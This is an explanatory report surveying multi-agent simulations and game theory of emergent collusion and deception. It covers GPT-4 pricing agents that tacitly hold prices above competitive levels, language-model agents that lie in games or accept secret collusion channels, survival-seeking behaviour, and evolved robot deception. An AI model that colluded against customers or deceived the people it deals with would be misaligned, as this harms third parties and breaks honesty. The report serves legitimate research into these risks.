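# What population-scale agent simulations show about emergent collusion and deception

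## What the simulations are, and what counts as emergent collusion or deception

An agent simulation is an experiment in which researchers put artificial agents into a shared environment and record how they interact. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran one with two competing sellers, each a program that used the language model GPT-4 to set a new price each round. They told each seller to maximise its long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating with its rival. Both sellers soon charged well above the competitive price, although they could not message each other.

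In this research, an agent is any program that chooses actions. It may follow a fixed rule, a policy learned in training, or the output of a large language model (LLM) that the program calls repeatedly with a prompt, a memory and some tools. Researchers build populations of such agents to see whether cooperation, price-fixing or lying appears without anyone asking for it. The practical interest is in how AI systems will behave in the real world. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation although those systems will soon interact with each other, and that one trained model can run as millions of instances because software is easy to copy. Whether a simulation can forecast what such a population will do depends on how the researchers built it and how they defined collusion or deception.

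### The parts of a simulation

The pricing experiment has the six parts that any simulation of this kind needs. The agents are the two sellers. The environment is a market that runs for 300 periods, with a formula for demand that turns the two prices into units sold. Customers shift towards the cheaper product, though not all at once, and some buy nothing. The payoff is profit, which is units sold times the difference between price and unit cost. Information is whatever an agent observes before it acts. Each seller sees both prices for the last 100 periods and its own sales and profit, but not the demand formula, and nobody tells it that its rival is also a program.

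A communication channel is any route by which agents can pass signals, and here the only one was the prices themselves. "No communication" rarely means that agents have no way to signal each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game without direct channels, in which sellers could still read a public listings board and used it to match prices to the penny.

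The last component is the rule for updating strategies, which determines how behaviour changes with experience. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, each seller wrote down its plans and insights at the end of a period, and the researchers included that note in the next prompt.

The updating rule also divides the research into families. In an evolutionary simulation, each agent carries a fixed strategy. The agents play, the strategies that earned more leave more copies in the next generation, and random changes occasionally produce a new strategy. This copying is called selection, and it works without any agent learning or intending anything.

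In reinforcement learning, each agent learns individually. It starts out knowing nothing, tries actions and shifts towards those that brought a higher reward. Q-learning, the algorithm behind much of the pricing research, estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation and updates its estimate after every move. Training is long and costly, which is one reason economists doubted that firms would ever let such algorithms set real prices.

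Language-model agents have already been trained on vast amounts of human text and can play passably from the first round. In most experiments the model stays fixed, and only the history and notes in its prompt change. These agents also respond to how plain-language instructions are worded, which *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) identifies as what distinguishes them from Q-learning algorithms. Some simulations fit more than one family. For example, *Evolving Deception* (2026) follows language-model agents that compete in bidding contests and evolve from round to round.

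### A social dilemma in numbers

Many of these environments contain a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), with A's payoff first in each cell.

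| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and since the table is symmetric, the same holds for B. Both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

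A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because an agent that defects alone rises from 3 to 5, and neither are the other two cells, because the exploited cooperator can rise from 0 to 1 by defecting. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and the only one in this table has the lowest total payoff, 2 compared with 5 or 6 in the other cells.

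For two sellers, "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting. The Nash equilibrium of a single round is the competitive price, and any price above it is supracompetitive. A second benchmark is the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the products would charge. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) computes both prices before evaluating its agents' behavior, which is common practice. The table leaves out the customers, who pay for the sellers' 3 and 3. Because customers bear that cost, the sellers' restraint looks like a cartel, though it would look like admirable cooperation if only the two players mattered.

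### What makes it collusion, and what makes it emergent

Collusion has no universal definition, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, but it usually means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires both secrecy and a departure from the rules the system's designer intended. A 2023 definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, discussed in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), requires neither secrecy nor intention, on the grounds that the harm is the same without them. This seems right for simulated agents, many of which are too simple to have intentions. Under this definition, collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of a third party or the system's purpose.

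Collusion is tacit when the agents sustain it by observing and responding to each other's actions, without messages or an agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes agents that converge on a strategy "solely from observing each other's actions". The distinction between tacit and explicit collusion may not last, since agents can communicate in ways very different from ours, and even a price with an odd number of cents could be a message.

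Definitions of algorithmic collusion differ on whether high prices are enough. Fish and colleagues deliberately use a broad definition, under which collusion has occurred whenever learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed. This includes cases where two sellers both price high only because neither has discovered that undercutting pays, even though one competent rival would bring the price down. A stricter definition requires that sellers retaliate against price cuts, making them not worthwhile. Fish and colleagues test for this separately by looking at how their sellers respond to each other's price changes. The distinction matters for predicting what better agents would do, because they should correct a mistake but might run a scheme of rewards and punishments more reliably.

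A pattern is emergent if it arises from the agents' interaction and the experimenter neither programmed nor requested it. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) provides an example. Agents meet in pairs, and each scores when it produces the same word as its partner. No agent scores for agreement across the population, so if the whole population settles on one word, that consensus is emergent. Agreement within a pair is not emergent, because the scoring rewards it directly.

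### Deception in agents that may have no beliefs

In the ordinary sense, a deceiver believes one thing and means to make somebody else believe another. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) formalises this and illustrates it with a small game. One agent is either weak or strong, and a second agent wants to attack it only if it is weak. The first deceives the second about its strength if it intentionally causes the second's decision, the second holds a false belief about that strength, and the first does not share that belief. The definition refers only to behaviour, but it still requires the agents to have beliefs and intentions.

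If a Q-learning algorithm plays the weak agent, its table of estimates comes to rate "signal strength" above "signal weakness" because signalling strength led to fewer attacks. The table holds expected rewards, and nothing in it is obviously a belief that the agent is weak or an intention to deceive. A fixed rule that won out through selection contains even less that could count as either. Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is an open question. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its working definition of deception because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to these models.

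Researchers studying animal behaviour faced this difficulty first, and AI researchers have borrowed their functional definition, which is based on what a signal does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) requires that the sender benefit, which separates deception from error, and it counts withholding a signal as deception, as well as sending a false one. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, sets three conditions: the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the sender's own. These conditions exclude hallucination, in which a model produces falsehoods that gain it nothing.

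The third condition brings back the earlier problem because it compares the receiver's belief with the sender's. For agents without beliefs, it is more practical to compare behaviour with facts. The pattern is deceptive if the sender's signal leads the receiver to act as it would in some other state of the world, and the sender gains from this. An earlier survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2023), also requires the effect to be systematic, so a single falsehood that happens to succeed does not count.

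This definition does not distinguish a plan to mislead from a habit that happens to benefit the agent. The difference matters because there is less reason to expect a habit learned in one game to reappear in another. Measurement is even cruder. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents announce their next move in a game about a shared biosphere and counted a lie whenever the move differed from the announcement, so its count includes agents that simply changed their plans as well as betrayals.

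### How hard the researchers pushed

In the same game, 44% of announcements were false when the researchers had not given the agents permission to lie, and 65% were false when they had. The 65% figure alone would give a poor idea of how often agents lie without permission. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, found that about half of the prompts imposed constraints that settled the outcome in advance. One study of fake news told its agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". Among simulations of deception and manipulation that reported enough to judge, only 28% avoided this sort of steering. Each result therefore needs a label for the degree of prompting, and four labels are enough.

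Instructed agents are told to collude or deceive. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, for example, studies malicious agents told to spread misinformation together or to manipulate an online marketplace. Such an experiment can measure how well agents collude and how much damage results, but it offers no evidence that they would have started on their own.

Collusion or deception is "offered" when researchers show an agent a way to do it and let the agent choose. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had four agents play a bluffing card game. They offered one agent a secret channel to a partner of its choice and told it that the channel was unfair to the others. Both the agent and the partner could refuse, so the decision to collude was their own, but the idea came from the experimenters.

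Incentivised agents are told only to maximise a payoff. This category is wide, and it includes the two sellers described at the start. That experiment used two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority and differed only in the next few lines. One repeated the goal, while the other encouraged risky or aggressive trials and mentioned undercutting. Sellers given the first prompt typically charged substantially more.

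The prompts for blind agents don't mention a payoff, but the model may know more than the prompt contains. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed language-model agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of foragers on a grid. It did not give them the goal of staying alive, but they behaved as if they had it. The paper attributes this to the models' training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. *The PIMMUR Principles* lists a Sugarscape experiment among the set-ups so famous that a model can easily infer what the researchers are studying.

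The labels come from work with language models but also apply to the other families of simulation. A reinforcement learner is incentivised by design, because its reward is the payoff. In an evolutionary simulation, the incentive comes from selection. Lying counts as offered if the researcher included it among the starting strategies, and as only incentivised if it had to arise through random change.

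### How large a population is

Many simulations relevant to populations are very small. The pricing experiment had two agents, the card game four, and Anthropic's pricing games three to eight. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studies how conventions form in a population of 16. Some simulations are larger. Anthropic set swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together, and *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) simulates social media with 256 or 1,024 agents. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) lists earlier work ranging from a town of 25 agents to OASIS, a social-media simulator that can hold a million.

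Researchers often simplify the agents to make large simulations feasible. Querying a live language model at each encounter would have been too expensive in the naming experiment described above, so the experiment reused policies that other researchers had extracted from four models, after a check that these closely reproduced the models' dynamics. This simplification is reasonable when agents choose between two words, but it would be harder to defend if they were negotiating.

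The number of agents matters for prediction because some phenomena appear only in large groups. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that two or three agents negotiating prices lack the scale at which communities form, opinions cascade or complex market dynamics develop. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, so safety tests of single agents can miss them. Tacit collusion also requires sellers to watch their rivals closely, which a seller can do with one rival but not with a thousand. However, deployed agents may all run on one underlying model, and copies can act alike without watching each other. A two-agent experiment cannot settle which of these effects is stronger.

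Running the same simulation at two sizes and comparing the results is also not enough, because agents in the larger population may have had less chance to act. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, agents appeared to change their opinions less often as the population grew. The researchers attributed this to surveying agents every 250 steps regardless of population size, which meant that fewer agents in a larger population had had a chance to act between surveys. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), which trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 neural networks to communicate, avoided this problem by raising the total number of interactions from 500,000 to 50 million, so that each agent had the same average amount of experience.

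## What game theory predicts about cartels and lies

Game theory provides the benchmark for these simulations by working out how agents would behave if each chose its best strategy given what the others do. Economists applied it to cartels and lying decades before anyone put a language model in a market. Their results show fairly precisely what self-interested agents could sustain, but predict much less precisely what those agents will actually do.

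### The condition for tacit collusion

Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same unit cost, and all customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If the sellers met only once, they would undercut each other until the price equalled the cost and nobody made a profit. If they meet every period, they can all earn more by charging the monopoly price until someone undercuts it, then charging the competitive price forever.

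Whether this works depends on patience, which economists express as a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A profit of 1 in the next period is worth δ today. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, compare what a seller earns by keeping to the high price with what it earns by cheating. If π is the monopoly profit per period, a loyal seller receives π/n for ever, which is worth

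π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts by a cent takes the whole market for one period. It earns almost exactly π, and then nothing, because the price war never ends. Loyalty is at least as good as cheating if π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If the interest rate per period is R, then δ = 1/(1 + R), so the same condition requires R to be at most 1/(n − 1).

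| Sellers | Each seller's share of the profit | Minimum discount factor | Maximum interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 1.0% |

Each extra seller hurts the cartel twice, since every member has a smaller share to protect and more customers to steal.

Sellers can sustain a larger cartel when the period between price changes is shorter. At an interest rate of 5% a year, sellers that set prices annually could sustain a cartel of at most 21 members. If they set prices daily, the rate per period drops to about 0.013% and the limit rises to roughly 7,500. Impatience is therefore unlikely to prevent a cartel among sellers whose software reprices every day or every minute. In reinforcement-learning experiments the researcher chooses δ, whereas a language-model agent told to maximise long-run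 profit has no explicit discount factor.

The threat of a price war is credible because competitive pricing is itself an equilibrium. Once the others have cut their prices, no seller gains by keeping its own high. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) restates James Friedman's general result from 1971, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a one-shot equilibrium.

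The argument needs an open-ended future. If two players know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, they defect in it. Cooperating in the round before then gains them nothing later, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that a small probability of facing an "irrational" opponent can restore cooperation in a long but finite game, because players then want to keep up a reputation. Whether simulated sellers know when their market closes can therefore affect whether they collude.

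The exact threshold is specific to this market. When products differ, an undercutter wins only some of its rivals' customers, which changes the calculation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, point to standard models of competition among a few firms in which larger groups need less patience than smaller ones.

### Many equilibria

Meeting the condition makes a cartel possible but doesn't rule out competition. A seller that expects its rivals to charge the competitive price can do no better than charge it as well. This is an instance of the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the worst payoff the others can force on it.

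In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, that floor is 1. Patient players can sustain an average payoff of 3 each by always cooperating, 2.5 each by taking turns exploiting one another, or many other averages above 1. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stricter version of the theorem, in which punishing must also be worthwhile for the punishers. It holds for every two-player game, and for larger groups under a condition that lets players reward those who carried out a punishment.

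As Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge, the theory does not predict which equilibrium an industry will reach. Both high and competitive prices among patient simulated sellers are consistent with it, and the simulation is useful because it shows which of the permitted outcomes a given kind of agent settles on. But the theory does rule out some explanations. In the market above, if prices stay high when δ is below the threshold, the threat of retaliation cannot be supporting them.

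Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested how group size affects this choice among equilibria by having 142 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two to nine. They set the payoffs so that the minimum discount factor was the same at every group size. When players could only cooperate or defect, the average cooperation rate was 57% in pairs and 13% in groups of nine. The researchers attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. If each opponent has an even chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them cooperate is 1 in 2 for a pair and 1 in 256 for a group of nine.

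They used this idea to set a second, stricter threshold for the discount factor, above which cooperating is the less risky choice. With their basic payoffs, the threshold rises from 0.67 for two players to 0.80 for three and 0.996 for nine. This correctly predicts that larger groups cooperate less. But the discount factor in the experiment was 0.998, above even the nine-player threshold, so the threshold doesn't explain why large groups cooperated so little.

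### When sellers cannot see who cheated

In the cases so far, every seller sees every price. Under these conditions, a cartel never needs to punish anyone because the threat is enough, so a researcher would see only steady prices. To find out whether a threat exists, the researcher has to force one seller to cut its price and watch how the others respond.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price, which depends on total output and random changes in demand. A low price could therefore result from overproduction or weak demand. The firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then produce at the one-shot equilibrium level for a fixed time before restricting output again. Overproducing brings a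 firm more profit now but makes a price war more likely. The cartel is stable when these two effects balance at the restricted output.

In this equilibrium nobody cheats, yet price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough. All the firms know that their rivals kept to the agreement, but they must still carry out the price war, because if low prices had no consequences, cheating would be profitable. In Green and Porter's numerical example, firms check the price weekly, and each week of normal trading has a 2.5% chance of setting off a ten-week price war, so there is about one a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. A price collapse in a simulated market may therefore be part of how collusion works, so it does not prove that collusion has failed.

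Imperfect observation makes cooperation harder to sustain as groups grow. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measured how far one player's action can shift the probabilities of what the others observe. If that influence is small enough for a given discount factor, play in every period must be close to a one-shot equilibrium. In many large games, the influence shrinks towards zero as players join. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) works through a prisoner's dilemma in which patient players can sustain cooperation in a finite group but not in an infinite one, where a lone defector goes unnoticed.

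Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, combine these quantities in the ratio (1 − δ)N/C, where N is the number of players and C is how much information the public signal can carry about individual behaviour. When each player's behaviour contains some independent randomness, cooperation is impossible if the ratio is large. For a given level of patience, the information a group needs to cooperate grows roughly in proportion to its size. Price wars work particularly poorly in large groups because they punish everyone, and so require patience that grows exponentially with the number of players.

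Large cartels can still work if they identify and punish individual rule-breakers. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors its members' sales, and those who break the rules can lose their syrup and ultimately their farms. Among AI agents, a shared log that attributes each action to an agent could identify rule-breakers in the same way, which an anonymous market price could not.

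Collusion is even harder to sustain when sellers observe the market privately, since one may see evidence of cheating that the others do not. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) shows that players who each receive an independent noisy signal defect in every round of the prisoner's dilemma if their strategies must remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. Communication can help by pooling what sellers know. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) shows that firms can gain from exchanging their own sales figures even when nobody can verify them at the time. After an unexpected swing in market shares, the reports let firms rebalance sales without a price war.

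### How much an agent can believe

Unverified sales reports between rival firms can be of some use, even though the firms have reasons to misreport. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that sending it does not reduce the sender's payoff and nobody can check it.

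In the simplest version, the hidden fact is a number m, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action y and wants it to equal m, with a loss of (y − m)². The sender wants the action to be higher than m by b, with a loss of (y − m − b)², so b measures their conflict of interest. If the receiver took every report literally, the sender would exaggerate by b, so exact and honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium.

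Vague reporting can be. The sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains m, and the receiver picks the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or it would misreport nearby values. Working this out makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length a, their lengths add up to

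Na + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since a must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The most informative equilibrium has the largest N that satisfies this inequality.

When b = 1/20, three intervals give 0.6, which is below 1, but four give 1.2, so the sender has three credible messages. They mean roughly "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47". The receiver learns more about low values, where claiming a low value goes against the sender's wish for a higher action. These three messages remove about 81% of the loss the receiver would expect with no information. When b = 1/100, there are seven messages. Once b reaches 1/4, not even two credible messages are possible, and the receiver should ignore whatever the sender says.

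An uninformative equilibrium, usually called babbling, exists at every b, because the sender has no reason to make messages informative if the receiver ignores them all. Here too, then, there are several equilibria. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the original proof that interval equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

Receivers in these equilibria are not systematically fooled because they understand the sender's incentives. A conflict of interest therefore leads to lost information rather than successful lies. An agent can profit repeatedly from deception only if its audience is more trusting than this model allows. Language-model agents may well be that trusting, but experiments have to measure whether they are.

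### Why lying pays best when liars are rare

Trust can also develop through experience. Suppose that a share x of senders lie, and that receivers believe a message with probability 1 − x, in line with how often messages have been true. If a believed lie earns v more than a believed truth, and lying carries a cost k, then the advantage of lying over honesty is

v(1 − x) − k.

With v = 4 and k = 1, the first liar in an honest population gains 3. The advantage falls to 1 when half the senders lie and disappears at three quarters. Lying depends on the trust that honest senders create, much as a harmless insect's wasp-like stripes protect it only if there are enough real wasps. The advantage shrinks only if receivers learn to trust messages less as lying spreads. If receivers keep believing everything, perhaps because their underlying model never changes, liars gain just as much when lying is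 common.

Raising the cost k from 1 to 3 in this example cuts the stable share of liars from three quarters to one quarter, and at 4 no sender gains by lying. The cost must be higher for liars than for honest senders, since an equal cost would leave the difference between their payoffs unchanged. Small costs can also matter. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends Crawford and Sobel's model with a second kind of message, on which misreporting is costly. As that cost shrinks towards zero, the most informative equilibrium survives, but the babbling equilibrium disappears unless it is the only one.

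Reputation can deter lying, because an agent caught lying loses future partners. It works less well if agents control their own records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), players choose which past signals to show new partners, and those who live long enough almost always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent with plenty of good references can keep showing them while it cheats. A platform that wants reputation to deter cheating should therefore keep the records itself.

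### How strategies spread

Equilibrium analysis does not explain how agents arrive at a strategy. Evolutionary simulations usually rely on one of two rules. Taylor and Jonker introduced replicator dynamics in 1978, for a population so large that chance averages out. If xᵢ is the share of agents using strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff across the population, then

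dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Strategies spread if they earn more than the average and decline if they earn less. In the lying example, this rule gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)[v(1 − x) − k], so with v = 4 and k = 1 the share of liars, x, moves towards three quarters from any mixed starting point. If x starts at zero it stays there, because the equation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses.

Cooperation, by contrast, often becomes more profitable as it becomes more common. Suppose agents play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with δ = 0.9. Some always defect, while others cooperate until their partner defects and then defect forever. The conditional cooperators earn more once they exceed about 6% of the population, and below that share they die out. Two simulations with identical rules can therefore end in opposite outcomes if they start with different shares of conditional cooperators.

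The Fermi rule, which borrows its formula from physics, suits finite populations. An agent A compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent B, and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. If B earns 1 more than A, the probability that A copies B is 0.52 when β is 0.1, 0.73 when β is 1, and almost 1 when β is 10. Agents sometimes copy a worse strategy, so a harmful one can spread by luck, especially in a small population. When β is small and a large population mixes freely, the average behaviour approaches replicator dynamics, only slower. A simulation's result may depend heavily on β, which the researcher chooses.

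### Predictions for simulated agents

Researchers can test these results. Adding sellers should generally weaken a cartel and lower prices, more sharply when sellers see only a noisy market price than when they see exactly what each rival charged. Letting sellers communicate should raise prices again, most of all where they cannot otherwise observe each other or have trouble settling on one of several equilibria.

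A larger conflict of interest between sender and receiver should make honest reports rarer. As the conflict grows, trusting receivers should suffer larger deceptions, while receivers that have learned the sender's incentives should stop listening. Counting only false statements would not reveal this difference, so researchers should also record whether the receivers acted on them.

All of these predictions assume that agents choose separately, which copies of one model may not do.

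## Evolutionary simulations, from tournaments to copied prompts

Game theory describes agents that work out their best strategy. Evolutionary simulations rely on selection instead.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) lists three conditions for evolution. Agents must differ in their behaviour, new agents must resemble earlier ones, and some behaviours must be more likely to spread than others. The replicator and Fermi rules are two formulas for how likely each behaviour is to spread. Most of the experiments below use cruder rules, such as copying the top fifth of the population.

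The political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) that the same program can represent several real processes. Successful individuals may leave more offspring, or individuals may keep what has worked for them or imitate others who are doing better. None of these processes requires anyone to be rational. Vallinder and Hughes add a commercial interpretation for AI agents, in which users and developers replace agents that do badly with new ones modelled on those that do well.

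Lying can spread in one of these populations because the payoffs and copying rule that the researchers chose favor it, or by luck, so its spread is not evidence that the agents meant to lie.

### Axelrod's tournaments and the norm that collapsed

In 1980 Axelrod described a computer tournament in which game theorists submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey of the field, every program played every other for 200 rounds, and Axelrod repeated the tournament five times to make the scores more reliable. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries for a second tournament, which Tit for Tat also won.

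A tournament ranks only the strategies that people enter. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) restored the surviving Fortran code of the entries and ran them again. Tit for Tat still won, but the original field especially favoured it, and new strategies struggled to beat it as long as most of the field were original entries. According to *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Axelrod later used simulated evolution to breed strong strategies, though from a base set of only 12.

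Axelrod's 1986 model is closer to the populations in this report, because its agents interact as a group and can punish each other. Each of 20 agents gets four chances per generation to defect, for example by cheating in an exam. Defecting earns 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other 19 agents. For each opportunity, the program draws a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the known chance that any given agent will see the defection. An agent that sees a defection may punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

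An agent's strategy consists of two inherited numbers. Boldness is the value of S below which the agent defects, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After each generation, agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, agents that scored at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations introduce new strategies.

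Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes. One population partly established a norm against defection, two ended with little boldness and little vengefulness, and in the other two the norm had collapsed, with frequent defection and almost no punishment. The pooled data from all generations showed a common path. At first, punishment lowers the scores of bold players, so boldness falls. Then vengefulness falls, because punishing lowers the punisher's own score by 2 and brings no benefit. Once hardly anyone punishes, boldness rises again.

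Axelrod then let agents also punish anyone who saw a defection and failed to punish it. Punishment under these "metanorms" had the same costs and depended on the same vengefulness number. The norm now took hold in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the population starts out vengeful enough.

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt both of Axelrod's models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations, the metanorm populations looked much as Axelrod had reported, but in the longer runs the norm usually collapsed. Axelrod's conclusion depended on the starting conditions, which made no difference in the long run.

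The norm fails because it works too well. Suppose that every agent punishes every defection it sees. A defection puts the defector 4 points ahead of each other agent, since it gains 3 and they each lose 1. Its expected punishment is 19 × 9 × S, or 171S, while each of the others spends an average of 2S on punishing. The defector's net lead is therefore

4 − 169S,

which is positive only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Only defections that almost nobody will see are worthwhile. But an agent that sees one of these and lets it pass is just as unlikely to be caught, so forgiving agents start to do better than vengeful ones. There are also long stretches without any defection, in which all agents score the same and vengefulness can drift downwards by chance. By the time somebody defects, there may be too few punishers left.

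If this explanation is right, a greater temptation to defect should help the norm survive, because metapunishers would have more occasions to punish. Galan and Izquierdo raised the payoff for defecting from 3 to 10, and the norm held in almost all runs.

Other changes reversed Axelrod's result. In the original model, an agent could lose up to 3,078 points in a round for failing to punish, compared with the 3 it could gain by defecting. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the cost and the penalty of metapunishment to a tenth, the norm soon collapsed. It also collapsed sooner when they made mutations ten times rarer, or when they replaced Axelrod's copying rule with one that repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score. Axelrod's theory of norms gives no reason to prefer either copying rule.

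Galan and Izquierdo acknowledge that real societies may change too fast for a model's long-run behaviour to matter, so a million generations may not be the right length for a forecast either. But the model does not specify how much real time a generation represents, so the argument for stopping at 100 is no better than the argument for running to a million.

### How robots came to mislead each other

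The agents in Axelrod's model could only cooperate, defect and punish. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) gave their agents a way to signal and let evolution determine whether the signals would mean anything. They evolved the robots' controllers in a physics simulation, then loaded them into real robots, which behaved the same way.

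Each run had 100 colonies of ten robots and lasted 500 generations. The robots searched a three-metre-square arena for food, which they had to distinguish from poison. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others might be pushed out. Each robot's genes set the connection strengths in its small neural network. These started at random, so the blue light had no set meaning at first.

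The researchers varied whether the ten robots in a colony were identical or unrelated, and whether the next generation came from the best fifth of individual robots or from all the robots in the best fifth of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with control colonies whose blue lights did not work.

In three of the combinations, the robots evolved useful signals and outperformed the controls. When colonies of identical robots competed against each other, 12 of the 20 runs produced robots that lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, robots lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. Robots that signaled food scored higher, averaging 260 compared with 197. Even so, none of these populations switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response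 would have destroyed their existing communication.

The exception was unrelated robots under individual selection. These robots tended to light up when far from the food, and their colonies did worse than the controls that had no lights. In 17 of the 20 runs, the robots still moved towards blue light.

Floreano and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the early generations, robots flashed at random, but those that found food stayed there, so more blue light came from near the food than from elsewhere. Heading for blue light was therefore a good way to find food, and once most robots did this, a robot that lit up elsewhere could reduce the competition at the food. This fits the functional definition of deception, because the light led others to move as they would if food were there, and the sender benefited, although no robot needed any notion of a rival or a false belief. The researchers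 had provided a light and a contest for food but no deceptive strategy, so these agents were incentivised to deceive, and the strategy itself evolved.

The robots' attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as the simple model of lying in the previous section would predict if receivers adapt.

Two years later, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined this process more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They used only unrelated robots and individual selection, again with 100 groups of ten, 500 generations and 20 runs. In a first experiment, they forced the robots to flash at random half the time, so robots that stayed near the food revealed its location. After the second generation, there was consistently more blue light near the food than elsewhere, and robots evolved to approach the light.

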